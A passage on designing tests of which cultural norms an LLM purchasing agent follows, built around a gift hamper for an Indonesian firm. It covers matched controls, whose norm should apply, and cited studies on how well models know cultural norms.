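| Nobody | Accept | Decline | Accept or decline |
| The supplier's country and the Indonesian firm | Decline | Decline | Decline |

If the agent declines in the original case, the tester can't tell whether it has returned to the base model's default or is following a rule against helping someone break the law. Removing the ban on the gift helps separate the two, because an agent that still declines is probably following the default. If the firm also forbids the gift, all three explanations predict the same choice, so the case can't distinguish them.

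The original case is also uninformative if the Indonesian panel would respect the foreign rule, because carry-over would then predict a refusal too. An agent that declined the forbidden hamper but accepted the permitted one would match the panel exactly, but it would also match a legal rule that allows whatever is not forbidden, so the tester would still need a matched control. An agent that always asks a manager fits any of the explanations, so the tester should count those answers separately.

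Even a perfect result on the Indonesian panel's answers would not show whose norm the agent should follow. People in the supplier's country might consider the same hamper a bribe. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) makes the general point that giving a model cultural knowledge does not determine which norms apply in a situation. Test designers often choose the norm in advance. In *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024), a user asks an agent to buy a clock for a friend in China, where a clock is an unlucky gift. The test applies the recipient's norm by requiring a good response to mention this.

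The firm has to decide which norm its purchasing agent should follow before anyone can say what the intended direction is. It could choose the stricter of the two norms, its own country's norm, or whatever both panels find acceptable. The tester would then put the same case to people in both countries and run it again with the agent working for the supplier. *Whose Norms?* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for cultural norms and personal preferences, where either the person acting or the person affected may favour the norm. If the tuned agent approves of the hamper even when it works for the foreign company, it has learned to apply Indonesian custom to everyone.

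An agent's ignorance of another country's norms could also look like fallback. *NormAd* (2024) reports that models did worst on norms about gifts, which can depend on details such as number, colour and presentation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four leading models' estimates with people's ratings of 150 everyday situations in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ, and using local languages helped only modestly. Indonesian training data would teach the agent little about what the supplier's side considers proper. The tester should therefore state both countries' norms in one version of the case. If the agent's choice changes only in that version, it probably lacked the information, whereas an unchanged choice would suggest that the decision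 reflects how it ranks the two norms.
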